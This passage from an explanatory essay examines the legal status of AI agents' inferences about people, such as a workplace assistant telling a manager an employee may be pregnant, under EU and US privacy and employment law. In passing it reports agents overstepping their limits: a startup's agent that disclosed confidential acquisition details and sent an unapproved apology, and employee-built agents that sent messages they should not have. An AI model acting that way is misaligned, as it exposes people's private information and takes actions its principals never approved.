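Notifying users and letting them correct conclusions afterwards can catch some of what the limits miss. Monteiro's team built the Reflective Layer, a tool that showed people each conclusion along with the messages behind it. A company could do the same before using a conclusion. But checking takes time. If a store of 1,000 statements were as accurate as the General User Model was in its email study, about 240 would be wrong, and the user would have to read all 1,000 to find them. Correcting a conclusion also reveals the true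 fact to the system, as Kaneko's simulated users found. And a notice sent only to the account holder doesn't reach other people the system has drawn conclusions about, such as the spouse with insomnia.

Consent to limited uses can therefore work for an agent's own user. At work, however, Maya is the subject of an inference that someone else receives, so she has to rely on rules that apply whether or not she agreed.

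### When an opinion counts as personal data

Under the GDPR, a company may process personal data with the person's consent, but also because a contract or a law requires it, or for the company's "legitimate interests" if the person's rights don't outweigh them. The GDPR gives people rights only over personal data, so those rights cover an inferred fact only if it counts as personal data.

The leading case is *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (C-434/16, 2017). Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed the same open-book examination four times. He asked the accountancy institute for all the personal data it held on him, and it sent him 17 documents but not his examination script. The Irish data protection commissioner agreed with the institute that a script was not generally personal data. The Irish Supreme Court referred the question to the CJEU, which disagreed with the commissioner.

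The judges held that personal data include opinions and assessments as well as objective facts, and need not be sensitive or private. The information only has to relate to the person through its content, purpose or effect. An examiner's comments met all three tests because they gave a view of Nowak's knowledge, existed to evaluate him and could affect his career. By the same reasoning, an entry reading "Maya may be pregnant" is her personal data because it is about her, its purpose is to plan around her, and it could change which projects she gets.

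In an earlier case, *YS and Others* (2014), the CJEU took a narrower view of personal data. Applicants for Dutch residence permits wanted to see the legal analysis in their files, and the court held that the facts about them were personal data but the analysis was not. An employer might compare the assistant's reasoning to that analysis to justify withholding it. The comparison would be weak for the conclusion "Maya may be pregnant", because that describes Maya, whereas the Dutch analysis was about how the law applied. It would be stronger for a note on how the assistant ranks staffing problems in general.

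The *Nowak* judges also recognised that the same information can relate to several people. The examiner's comments were about both Nowak and the examiner. Similarly, a colleague's message saying that Maya looked tired can be personal data about both of them, and Maya can have rights over it even if she didn't write it. The GDPR exempts a private individual who keeps notes on friends for purely personal reasons, but the exemption doesn't cover the company that supplies the software.

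Correction is harder. Nowak could not use his right to correct data to improve his answers, because the institute kept them to show what he knew at the time, mistakes included. The judges said the data would be inaccurate if, for example, scripts were mixed up or comments didn't record what the examiner thought. Maya's employer could argue that its entry accurately records a 69% estimate, even if she isn't pregnant. However, the CJEU said accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. The employer keeps the entry to predict an absence, so if she has no leave planned, the entry is wrong for that purpose.

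### Sensitive facts that someone has to deduce

The GDPR bars companies from processing special category data, including data on health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. An employer's legitimate interests are not among the exceptions. Maya would therefore have stronger protection if a guess about her health counted as health data.

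In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20), decided on 1 August 2022, the CJEU held that the special categories of personal data cover data that can reveal a person's sexual orientation "by means of an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction", as quoted by ZWP online. A Lithuanian law required people who received public funds to declare their interests, including those of a spouse or partner, and the authorities published the declarations online. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* explains that the man who brought the case had faced a sanction for not filing a declaration. A partner's name is not sensitive in itself, but the law firm Wiggin notes in its summary that readers could use it to deduce both partners' sexual orientation. The judges also thought that a generic reference to the partner would have been enough.

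The following year the CJEU extended this reasoning to large collections of data in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*. If Facebook links a user to their visits to a website about a sensitive subject, such as a gay dating site, it may be processing special category data, even if the information revealed is wrong or the company didn't mean to learn it. The court added that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set unless an exception applies.

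In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024), the CJEU held that customers' orders for medicines from a German pharmacist on Amazon were health data, even though it was only probable that the medicines were for the person who ordered them. Maya's employer could therefore not avoid the rules on health data by arguing that 69% falls short of knowledge.

Together, these rulings help Maya even though the message mentioned only leave. A manager could deduce a pregnancy by combining the message with what she already knew, just as readers of the Lithuanian website could deduce someone's sexual orientation. Van Bael & Bellis' *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* advises companies that deleting sensitive fields from a database may not be enough, and that they should also check for proxies and inferences.

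It is hard to set a limit on what counts as health data. If every entry that helps to reveal a pregnancy counted, most office calendars would be unlawful, which is Solove's objection to protecting categories of data. The CJEU has not gone that far. The partner's name and the medicine orders each pointed to the sensitive fact almost directly, whereas Maya's entries do so only after someone combines them. A reasonable reading is that the employer starts processing health data when the assistant combines the entries into a conclusion about her health, or makes that conclusion easy for a reader to draw. The employer could then still use the calendar for meetings, but the CJEU has not yet decided a case like this.

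### Purpose limitation and the right to object

The GDPR also limits what a company may do with ordinary data. The company must collect the data for specified, explicit purposes and may not then use them in a way incompatible with those purposes. To judge compatibility, it has to consider how the old and new purposes are linked, the setting in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, how the new use could affect the person, and any safeguards.

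Maya's employer can show some link between the two purposes, since calendars and staff cover both concern who is available. Most of the other factors count against the employer. Maya entered her appointments so that colleagues could arrange meetings, the inference concerns her health, and she could lose a project because of it. Encryption, a typical safeguard, would not help because the manager received the message through the proper channel.

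An employer can avoid this test by describing the original purpose broadly. If the staff notice says "workforce planning", predicting who will take leave arguably falls within it. European regulators advised in 2013 that vague purposes, such as improving users' experience, are usually not specific enough. Under that advice, "being helpful" is probably too vague a purpose for a consumer agent, but "workforce planning" is harder to judge.

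People can also object when a company relies on its legitimate interests to process their data. The 1995 Directive, which the GDPR replaced, required the person to have compelling grounds. Under the GDPR, Maya need only give grounds relating to her own situation, and the company must stop unless it can show compelling reasons that override her interests. An employer would probably struggle to show such reasons for guessing that she is pregnant when it already has the handover date. However, Maya can object to the guess only if she knows about it.

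### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. A leaked draft would have undone much of the CJEU's ruling in C-184/20. According to Gibson Dunn's *EU Digital Omnibus Package*, only data that directly reveal a trait would have kept the stronger protection. The news site PYMNTS quotes the draft as excluding information derived by an "intellectual operation involving comparison, cross-referencing, collation or deduction". The drafters borrowed this wording from the ruling.

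The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025), a British research body, gave an example of what this could mean at work, and it is almost the same as Maya's case. A courier company tracks its employees' phones, notices that one regularly visits a health clinic at lunchtime, and infers an illness. Under the draft, the inference would have lost its special protection, and the employer could have kept it on record for decisions about promotions and tasks.

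The Commission removed this change before publishing the proposal, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*. Newman (2025), in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*, reported that Anu Talus, who chairs the European Data Protection Board, was "quite relieved". But the published version added new grounds for using sensitive data to develop and operate AI.

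The Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, announced its position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Commission had wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that data would not count as personal for a company just because someone else could identify the person. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council kept the existing definition. This dispute matters little to Maya, because her employer's system has her name.

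The Council's proposed Article 88bis is more important for agents. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that it would let companies rely on legitimate interests instead of consent when they process personal data to develop or operate an AI system. Many companies already rely on legitimate interests for training, though lawyers dispute whether they may. "Operate" would also cover an assistant that reads a calendar every morning.

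Critics and reporters describe the article's effect differently. The campaign group noyb, in *AI*, argues that companies' interests would automatically take priority, even over those of people who were never their customers. It argues that the article's references to the right to object and to existing safeguards add nothing, because those would apply anyway. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, also calls the legal basis shaky, but describes the change as keeping the existing legal ground and the right to object. If regulators still weigh each case, Maya would lose little. If they treat any use of AI as justified, she would have to object case by case to processing she may not know about.

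Legitimate interests alone would still not cover sensitive data. The presidency of the Council of the EU suggested limiting the new exception for AI to "incidental and residual" processing, where a company ends up with sensitive data it did not set out to use. The exception would then cover a clinic appointment that an assistant comes across while searching a mailbox for something else. It should not cover a conclusion the assistant wrote about Maya's health, because the assistant produced that information itself.

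Another part of the Commission's proposal would make inferences harder to discover. Companies could refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than protecting their data. The data protection authorities want the rule to require an abusive intention, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Without that requirement, an employer could refuse or charge an employee who asks for her file because she suspects discrimination, on the ground that her purpose goes beyond data protection.

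None of these changes was law in early December 2026. Rudl expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027 and then negotiate with the Council and Commission. Only the package's separate changes to the EU's AI Act have taken effect. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) conclude in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act does not adequately deal with agents that move personal information between private and professional settings.

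### American state laws

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the legal status of inferred facts depends on the state. The California Consumer Privacy Act lists inferences as personal information if a company draws them to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics or behaviour. In March 2022 the state's attorney general gave the opinion that people could see inferences a company had generated itself, even if it had started from public records. A company may withhold trade secrets, such as its algorithm, but has to justify doing so.

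The opinion covers only inferences that a company uses for a profile. It would not apply, for example, when a shop works out a customer's full postcode to deliver a parcel. This distinction makes sense for agents, because it separates conclusions that serve one task from conclusions that the system keeps to describe a person. Maya's entry would be the second kind, so the opinion would cover it. However, the opinion does not bind courts. California's right to delete also covers only information that a company collected from the person, so Maya might be able to read the guess but not have it erased.

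Colorado regulates inferences more directly. Under rules in force since July 2023, a "sensitive data inference" is one that a company draws from personal data, alone or combined with other data, and uses to indicate someone's health, religion, sexual orientation, ethnic origin or citizenship. The IAPP piece gives the example of location data showing that someone visited a mosque. A company needs consent to process such an inference unless the purpose would be obvious to an ordinary person and the company deletes the inference and the data behind it within 24 hours, shares them with nobody, and uses them for no other purpose.

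This rule handles the problem the CJEU left open. Because it depends on what the company uses the data to indicate, a wine-tasting entry stays ordinary data until someone uses it to indicate a pregnancy. The rule is close to Nissenbaum's proposal to restrict the combination of facts and leave the individual facts unrestricted. Its weakness is that a company can claim it was predicting absences rather than health.

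Washington State's My Health My Data Act has been in force for most companies since March 2024. It covers health information that a company infers from non-health data, including by machine learning, when the company uses it to link a person to a health condition. The Act also lets individuals sue. Since July 2026, Connecticut's right to see one's own data has expressly included inferences.

Most of these laws don't cover people acting as employees. California's has covered them since 2023, when an exemption for staff data expired. Since January 2026, its regulations have also required companies to do a risk assessment before they start using automated processing to infer an employee's health, performance or movements from systematic observation at work. The company does the assessment itself and doesn't have to show it to Maya.

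### A right to reasonable inferences

Oxford researchers Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that European law protects inferences less than other personal data. They observed that even when an opinion counts as personal data, the CJEU had been reluctant to use data protection law to judge whether it was sound. In the *Nowak* case, for example, an exam candidate could see his examiner's comments but could not use that law to argue that the examiner had marked him unfairly.

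Their proposed right covers "high-risk" inferences, which invade privacy or damage a reputation, are hard to verify, and feed into important decisions. Before drawing one, a company would have to justify three things:

- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision at hand;
- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

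Afterwards, the person could challenge an inference as unreasonable. Maya's employer would have to explain why declining a wine tasting is an acceptable basis for a conclusion about her body, and why it needs that conclusion to plan cover. It would struggle to explain either, however good the statistics were. The proposal's main strength is that an inference can be unreasonable even if it is correct.

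Critics can reply that the GDPR already requires fairness, accuracy and a balance of interests, and that the CJEU has strengthened the law on sensitive inferences since 2019. These protections weaken the case for a new right over guesses about health or religion. The proposed right would add most for inferences that are not special category data, such as a guess that Maya is about to resign or a label like "unreliable".

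"Reasonable" is also vague. A 69% chance might justify a reminder but not a decision about someone's job, and judges would have to set such standards one industry at a time. Proving reliability could also increase the intrusion. To show that its guesses are right 69% of the time, the employer would have to check them against actual pregnancies, including those of staff who had told nobody. Regulators could avoid this by requiring the employer to justify its choice of data and purpose before it tests anything, and many inferences would fail that requirement.

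American courts might see the proposal as a restriction on speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of pharmacy records for drug marketing, reasoning that creating and sharing information is speech. Mainz's Inference Principle also supports a moral objection to the proposal. Both objections are weaker when the proposal applies to an employer's decisions about its staff, which the law already regulates heavily, than when it applies to what people may think or publish.

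### What Maya could demand

Suppose Maya suspects the assistant has drawn a conclusion about her. The table shows what she could ask of a private employer large enough for California's law to apply.

| Demand | European Union | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the stored guess | Yes | Yes, if the company uses it for a profile | No right as an employee |
| Correct it | Yes, though the employer may say it accurately records an estimate | Yes, if it is inaccurate | No right as an employee |
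| Delete it | Yes, if the processing was unlawful or her objection succeeds | Doubtful, because the company generated it | No right as an employee |
| Stop further guesses | She can object, and can argue that no exception allows the use of health data | She can ask the company to limit its use of sensitive data, with exceptions | No right as an employee |

In the EU, Maya could also complain to a data protection authority or claim compensation. She might have trouble learning who received the message. In *Pankki S* (C-579/21, 2023), the CJEU held that a bank customer was not generally entitled to the names of employees who had looked at his data on the bank's instructions, unless he needed them to exercise his rights. Maya could argue that she needs the names, since she can't correct her manager's impression without knowing that her manager received the message.

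If Maya had instead used a personal assistant at home, Colorado's rule would protect her as a consumer. The assistant's provider would need her consent before using her data to indicate a pregnancy, unless it met the conditions for quick deletion. Her guests and relatives would be in a much weaker position, because the provider may have no way to identify or contact them.

All the rights in the table require Maya to make a request, and she has no obvious reason to make one. European law partly solves this by requiring a company that obtains personal data from somewhere other than the person to tell them, usually within a month. In *Másdi* (C-169/23, 2024), the CJEU treated data that an organisation generates itself as falling under this rule. Maya's employer would therefore have to tell her what kinds of data its assistant generates about her, but a general notice about "availability predictions"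 might be enough, and she would still not know that her manager has been told to expect her leave.

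## Agents in the workplace

Maya's manager can act on the message by giving her next project to a colleague, postponing her promotion or, if the company is cutting jobs, adding her to the list. A shop that guesses a customer is pregnant can do little more than change its adverts, and she can shop elsewhere. Maya's employer decides what she earns and holds most of the records of her working day. It also chooses the assistant and owns the accounts the assistant reads, so she would have to find another job to get away from it.

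### Whose assistant is it?

An assistant at work can serve one worker, a team or management. OpenAI's dots, which people can reach through Slack and Teams, could fill any of these roles, so it is hard to judge the risk from the product's name alone.

| Assistant | Who normally reads its messages | How a conclusion about Maya could reach her manager |
|---|---|---|
| Maya's own, on a company account | Maya | The company searches the account, or an email the assistant drafts for her contains a hint |
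| One shared by her team | Everyone in the channel | A colleague asks who can take a client in spring, and the answer leaves Maya out |
| One that reports to managers | Managers | It sends the conclusion directly |

The company owns the account for Maya's own assistant, even though that assistant seems the safest. According to Microsoft's documentation, administrators can search users' prompts to its Copilot assistant and Copilot's answers. If Maya asked a work assistant about time off for antenatal appointments, she would leave a record that her employer could find.

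Employees also build their own agents, some of which can read company data. Human Resources Director's *Employee-built AI agents have access to HR data, report finds* (2026) describes a September survey of more than 1,100 full-time workers by Clutch, a business reviews site. Of these, 64% had tried to build an agent, and nearly all of those had succeeded. About half of the builders said their agents could access employee or HR information, and about half also reported that an agent had sent something it shouldn't have, such as an email. The survey relies on workers' own accounts and doesn't show how many of those messages concerned a colleague, but it suggests that a company could set careful limits on its official assistant and still have dozens of other agents without such limits.

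Some agents' mistakes reach people outside the company. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which a startup's agent gave an outside party confidential information about a possible acquisition, then sent an apology that nobody had approved.

### What permission to open a file leaves out

In a comedy sketch posted on TikTok on 1 December 2026, an employee called Brenda asks Microsoft Copilot to help write her goals for the first quarter. Copilot finds a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and suggests that she plan around her job ending in February. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) reports that security researchers see real cases like this.

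Microsoft 365 Copilot shows a user only company data that the user already has permission to view. But many employees can open far more than anyone intended, because a colleague once shared a site with the whole company or nobody has reviewed a group's membership for years. Finding a sensitive file used to take hours of searching, and few people bothered. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that secures AI agents for businesses, told John that permission systems relied on this effort to deter curious people, but agents "don't get frustrated or tired". Bargury has a product to sell and gave no figures, but Microsoft also calls oversharing one of the most common risks of introducing Copilot, even though it would prefer to reassure its customers.

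When the Supreme Court let the FBI withhold Charles Medico's rap sheet, it used the term "practical obscurity" for the protection people have when information about them is scattered and hard to compile. Copilot removes this protection without breaking any access rule.

Extra safeguards can also fail. In February 2026 Microsoft acknowledged that a coding error had let Copilot Chat summarise emails labelled confidential, even where companies had set policies to block this. The emails were in users' own Sent and Drafts folders, so the error exposed less than it might have.

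The company in the sketch could solve Brenda's problem by restricting access to the file, but that would not help Maya, because the conclusion about her is not in any file. Her manager is allowed to open the calendar, the guest list for the wine tasting, the chat about the trip and the handover request, so a permission check would approve all four.

Permission systems also grant access to a person, while the norms of contextual integrity depend on the role that person is acting in. Suppose someone in human resources handles medical certificates and also sits on a promotion panel. They may open Maya's certificate in the first role but should not use it in the second. An assistant that helps them write notes for the panel can read the certificate under the same login, and the permission system does not stop it from using what it reads.

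### H&M's notes on its staff

Managers can compile intimate files on staff without AI. The Swedish clothing company H&M employed several hundred people at a service centre in Nuremberg. From 2014 at the latest, team leaders there held a "Welcome Back Talk" with staff returning from holiday or sick leave, even after short absences. In many cases they recorded what the person had said, including holiday experiences, symptoms and diagnoses. Through casual conversations, some supervisors also learned about employees' private lives, from harmless details to family problems and religious beliefs. The company kept the notes permanently on a network drive, where up to 50 other managers could read some of them.

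These details come from a statement by Hamburg's data protection commissioner, published by the EDPB as *Hamburg Commissioner Fines H&M 35.3 Million Euro for Data Protection Violations* (2020). Managers combined the notes with detailed assessments of employees' work to build profiles, which they used in employment decisions. The practice came to light in October 2019, when a configuration error opened the drive to the whole company for several hours. The commissioner ordered H&M to freeze the drive, obtained about 60 gigabytes of records and questioned witnesses. H&M apologised and followed his suggestion to pay the employees considerable compensation. DW reported in *H&M fined €35 million for privacy breaches* that the fine was then Germany's largest under the GDPR.

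The commissioner said that combining details of people's private lives with records of their activities had made the intrusion particularly serious. That is close to Solove's account of aggregation. Employees had offered many of the details in friendly conversation, but some of the notes stated diagnoses, so H&M would have been wrong to keep those notes even without combining them with other records. The case is therefore weaker authority for Maya, whose employer held only ordinary records until the assistant combined them.

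H&M's supervisors had to hold the talks, remember them and write them up. An assistant that joins meetings and takes notes, a feature OpenAI is developing for dots, could produce a similar file without any manager deciding to keep one. An accident like the one at H&M would also be less likely to expose the assistant's conclusions if they sat in a memory store that no one opened.

### Tracking a state employee's car

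An employer can have a good reason to investigate someone and still go too far. New York State's Department of Labor suspected Michael Cunningham, a senior official there, of missing work and falsifying his time records. After he eluded an investigator who was following his car, the state's Inspector General took over and had a GPS device attached to the car. This device and two replacements recorded all the car's movements for a month, including evenings, weekends and several days of holiday in Massachusetts. A hearing officer upheld 11 charges, and the department dismissed him.

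In *Matter of Cunningham v New York State Dept. of Labor* (2013), the New York Court of Appeals held that the state did not need a warrant to track an employee's car. A public employer may carry out a work-related search if it is reasonable, meaning that the employer had a good reason to start and the search stayed within what that reason required. Cunningham's suspicious time records justified starting the search. But tracking the car around the clock for a month went too far, because it covered "much activity with which the State had no legitimate concern". Investigators had removed a device from the car three times when it suited them, so they could have removed one before his holiday.

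All the GPS evidence the state used against Cunningham came from business hours. Courts ordinarily allow evidence from the acceptable part of an excessive search, but the judges excluded all of it because GPS makes constant tracking so easy. An employer that makes no reasonable effort to avoid tracking people outside business hours therefore cannot use even the evidence it could have collected properly. The court dismissed four charges and upheld seven, some of them because toll records showed the same trips.

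The two-part test fits an assistant well. Maya's employer has a good reason to let software read calendars, since people need to arrange meetings, but that reason does not extend to drawing conclusions about her health from the entries. If judges applied the *Cunningham* approach to evidence here, the company could not defend itself by pointing out that the four entries it used all concerned work.

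The ruling helps Maya less than the test does. It applies to public employers, and the judges limited tracking to working hours. All of Maya's records come from work, so that limit would not protect her. Judge Abdus-Salaam, who agreed with the result but would have required a warrant, raised a concern closer to Maya's situation. She wrote that even tracking limited to working hours would reveal private information, and quoted an earlier decision that GPS shows a person's political, religious and romantic ties "by easy inference".

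### Private life cannot shrink to nothing

In 2007 a private company in Romania dismissed Bogdan Bărbulescu for sending personal messages on its computers. The company had told him to open a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers, and it recorded his messages from 5 to 13 July. When he said he had used the account only for work, managers produced a 45-page transcript of his conversations with his brother and fiancée, some of them intimate. Romanian courts upheld the dismissal.

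In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights held by eleven votes to six that the Romanian courts had not properly protected Bărbulescu's private life and correspondence. His employer had banned all personal use of its computers, and he had signed the rules. Even so, the judges wrote that "an employer's instructions cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero".

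The judges in *Tuggle* worried that people can reasonably expect less privacy the more surveillance they live with. *Bărbulescu* answers that worry for the workplace: an employer can't remove all protection by announcing that it reads everything. The *Bărbulescu* judges also listed the factors that national courts should weigh when an employer monitors communications.

| Factor | Bărbulescu | Maya |
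|---|---|---|
| Clear notice in advance | He knew of the ban on personal use, but apparently not that the company might read his messages | She may know that an assistant reads calendars, but probably not that it makes predictions |
| Extent of monitoring | All his messages on the account, for nine days | Everyone's calendars and chats, with no end date |
| Legitimate reasons | Possible risks, such as damage to computer systems, that he had not caused | Planning cover |
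| Less intrusive methods | The Romanian courts did not examine this properly | Ask her, or use the handover date she gave |
| Consequences, and use of the results | Dismissal | Possibly a lost project, based on entries she made to arrange meetings |
| Safeguards | Nobody established when the company had read the messages | None that she knows about |

Maya would have a strong argument on most of these points, especially the one about less intrusive methods. But *Bărbulescu* concerned an employer reading messages, whereas Maya objects to what the assistant concluded from them. She could reply that the judges count information derived from monitoring internet use as part of private life, and that this should include conclusions drawn from her chats.

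The decision is also weaker than its best-known sentence suggests. It required national courts to weigh these factors but did not ban any kind of monitoring. The six dissenting judges stressed that countries have wide discretion in this area, and only six of the 34 countries surveyed had explicitly regulated privacy at work. The court awarded Bărbulescu €1,365 for his legal costs but no compensation for losing his job.

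### Consent from someone who needs the job

An employer could try to avoid these questions by asking staff to consent to the assistant. According to the European Data Protection Board's 2020 guidelines on consent, employees are unlikely to be able to refuse without fearing consequences, so consent is not a valid legal basis for most processing at work. There are exceptions, such as when a film crew wants to record in part of an office and staff who refuse to be filmed get equivalent desks elsewhere and suffer no penalty.

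An assistant that reads a whole team's records can't easily offer an equivalent alternative to someone who opts out. If Maya opted out, her colleagues would have to schedule around the gap in its records. Opting out might also reveal something. Suppose the company let staff opt out of predictions about their health, and Maya did so in October. A manager who could see the change might wonder why, as Kaneko's simulated agents did when uninsured users refused to discuss insurance.

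Staff representatives can refuse more easily, because their refusal reveals nothing about any one employee. Article 88 of the GDPR allows countries and collective agreements to set more specific rules for employment. In *K GmbH* (C-65/23, 2024), the CJEU held that such agreements must still meet the GDPR's general requirements, so a works council can negotiate stricter limits on an assistant but can't waive Maya's rights.

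### The European ban on inferring emotions

The EU's AI Act forbids employers to use AI to infer employees' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban also covers schools and universities and has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. One reason for the ban is the imbalance of power at work. Another is that the science of inferring emotions is weak, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations.

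The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* interpret the ban on inferring emotions at work as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice, a posture or a way of typing. A call centre may not use voice recognition to track whether its staff are angry, though it may track its customers. A company may not use the sound and images of video calls to monitor a team's mood. But software that infers emotions from the content of written text falls outside the ban.

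The same conclusion can therefore get different legal treatment. Gumbo, the assistant from Shaikh's team, inferred that one of its users was unhappy at work. The guidelines would treat that inference as illegal if an employer's system based it on how someone typed, but the ban would not apply if the system based it on what the person typed. Nissenbaum would judge the conclusion by what it reveals and who receives it, regardless of how the software reached it.

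The Commission's reading is open to challenge. The sentence in the Act that bans these systems doesn't mention biometric data. The Commission takes the biometric limit from the Act's separate definition of an "emotion recognition system", and the Commission's guidelines are not binding. The imbalance of power, one of the two reasons for the ban, applies just as much to written messages. The other reason, the weak science of reading emotions from faces, applies less clearly to text, since someone who writes "I dread Mondays" has said a good deal about how they feel.

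The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* identifies other gaps in the Act's ban on inferring emotions at work. It is unclear whether the ban covers a tool that mainly transcribes meetings but can also detect emotions, or software that infers intentions, such as by predicting from an employee's face on video calls that they will resign.

The exceptions are narrow. An employer may not measure general stress or look for burnout or depression, even if it says it wants to help. It may detect anxiety or lack of concentration where they create a specific danger, for example when someone handles dangerous chemicals, but may not then use the data to assess that person's work. Physical states such as pain and fatigue don't count as emotions, so the ban doesn't cover software that warns a tired lorry driver. It also doesn't cover software that identifies whether someone is ill or, by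 the same reasoning, software that guesses that Maya is pregnant.

If Maya delivered food through an app, another EU law, the Platform Work Directive, would cover the guess about her. The directive, which EU countries had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, forbids platforms to use automated monitoring or decision-making systems to infer a worker's health, religion, ethnic origin, sexual orientation or trade union membership. The ban applies to the inference, whatever data the platform uses. But it protects only people who work through digital platforms, so office workers have no equivalent protection.

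The AI Act's wider rules for "high-risk" systems may eventually help office workers. They cover employment uses, such as software that evaluates staff or influences promotions. The EU has postponed these rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Gardhouse and colleagues point out that classification depends on the provider's intended use, so a general-purpose assistant may not qualify as high-risk. They also doubt that impact assessments suit agents, because a company has to describe in advance what personal data the software will process and why.

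### American limits on asking

US federal law mostly regulates what employers ask and how they treat people. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer may not question employees about disabilities or require medical examinations unless this is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the Act, said in 2000 guidance that asking an employee's colleague, relative or doctor about a disability also counts as an inquiry. If a manager asked an AI assistant which staff had depression, a lawyer could argue that this was like asking a colleague.

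A proactive agent doesn't fit this rule well, because the Act restricts inquiries and examinations, and no one asked about Maya. The Act would not cover her anyway, since an ordinary pregnancy is not a disability, and the same guidance allows an employer to ask a pregnant employee when her baby is due.

The rules on genetic information come closer to covering agents. Employers may not request this information, which includes a family's medical history. The EEOC's regulations count an internet search about someone as a request if it is done in a way that is likely to turn up such information. A company might break the rule without asking an employee anything if its assistant searched for the employee online and learned that the employee's parent had Huntington's disease. No similar federal rule covers a pregnancy that an assistant infers from a calendar.

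Maya's main federal protection is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which has expressly covered pregnancy since 1978. It forbids employers with at least 15 employees to treat someone worse because she is pregnant, but it doesn't forbid them to find out that she is. In December 2024 the EEOC said an employer could break the law by using heart rate, fatigue or temperature data from a wearable device to infer that an employee is pregnant and then dismissing her because of it. The violation in that example is the dismissal, not the inference alone. If Maya's manager takes no action against her, Title VII gives her little basis for a complaint.

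### Notice laws in the states

Connecticut, Delaware and New York require private employers to tell staff about electronic monitoring. New York's law, in force since May 2022, covers employers that monitor email, telephone or internet use. They must give new employees written notice, get an acknowledgement and post the notice where staff can see it. Once employers have met these requirements, the three states' monitoring laws don't restrict what they may conclude from the records. A sentence in Maya's welcome pack could meet New York's written notice requirement without telling her that an assistant might predict her leave.

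Newer laws focus on decisions. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that lead to discrimination in decisions such as promotion and dismissal, and it requires them to tell staff when they use AI in these decisions. From January 2027, California's regulations will require employers to notify staff, and in many cases let them opt out, when software replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in decisions such as pay, promotion and the allocation of work. In Maya's case a person makes the decision after reading a suggestion, so the employer could argue that the software has not replaced anyone's judgement.

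A California bill, the No Robo Bosses Act, would have barred employers from using automated systems to infer a worker's protected characteristics, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025.

### Could the company plan cover without guessing why?

Employers have good reasons to monitor some of what staff do. Unusual downloads may mean that someone is stealing customer data, and a bank has a legal duty to supervise its traders' messages. In *Bărbulescu*, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a company has a legitimate interest in running smoothly and in checking that its employees do their jobs. These aims justify looking for particular things, and a system can detect large file transfers to a private account without recording who avoids wine.

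Safety is a harder case. Suppose Maya worked with a solvent that can harm a foetus. An assistant that inferred her pregnancy at eight weeks could prompt the company to move her before she told anyone. But the company could instead warn everyone who handles the solvent and offer a confidential way to ask for other work, which would also protect people whose pregnancies the assistant missed. In *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), the US Supreme Court rejected a battery maker's policy of keeping fertile women out of jobs that exposed them to lead, leaving such decisions to the women.

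Employers also have legal duties towards pregnant staff, but those duties generally start when the employee tells them. The federal Pregnant Workers Fairness Act requires employers to accommodate limitations that the worker or her representative has told them about. The EU's 1992 directive on pregnant workers defines a pregnant worker as one who has informed her employer. An employer therefore doesn't need to predict pregnancies to comply with either law.

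Workload planning is the reason that best fits the message about Maya. A manager who learns of a long absence at the last minute may have to overload the rest of the team, which is unfair to them. The company as a whole can plan using only totals. If 400 of 10,000 employees are pregnant at any time and a pregnancy lasts about nine months, roughly 44 will give birth each month. Chance alone would keep that number between about 31 and 57 in most months, so the company could hire a pool of temporary staff without guessing who is pregnant. The assistant in the earlier example would be less useful for this planning, because it flagged only 54 of the 400 and wrongly flagged 24 other people.

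Totals don't help Maya's own manager, who needs to know whether she will be away. But Maya has already asked to finish her handover by the end of February, so the assistant could remind the manager of that date and suggest asking her what cover the work will need from March. Using the invented figures from earlier, a manager who knew only about the handover would estimate an 11% chance that Maya is pregnant, compared with 69% after the assistant combined all four facts. The handover date also gives more warning than the 30 days' notice that American law normally requires for foreseeable family leave.

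The reason for an absence helps an employer predict its length. This matters because hiring takes time, and cover for a three-week course is very different from cover for nine months of leave. But Maya knows how long she will be away and the assistant doesn't, so the manager can ask her. If she prefers not to answer yet, the manager has to plan with some uncertainty, as managers do when someone might resign. The inconvenience is greatest in small teams with specialised jobs, where a few more weeks of warning would help a lot.

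Employers also have a selfish reason to avoid the guess. A manager who doesn't know about a pregnancy can't have punished someone for it, so lack of knowledge is a strong defence against a discrimination claim. The assistant's message weakens that defence. In *Danosa* (C-232/09, 2010), the CJEU held that an employer who learns of a pregnancy without formal notice is still bound by the rules against dismissal. It is unclear whether a 69% guess counts as learning. But if the manager reassigns Maya's project the following week for an unrelated reason, the company will have to explain the timing, and Maya's lawyer can ask for the message.

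## Design limits on what an agent may remember, conclude and say

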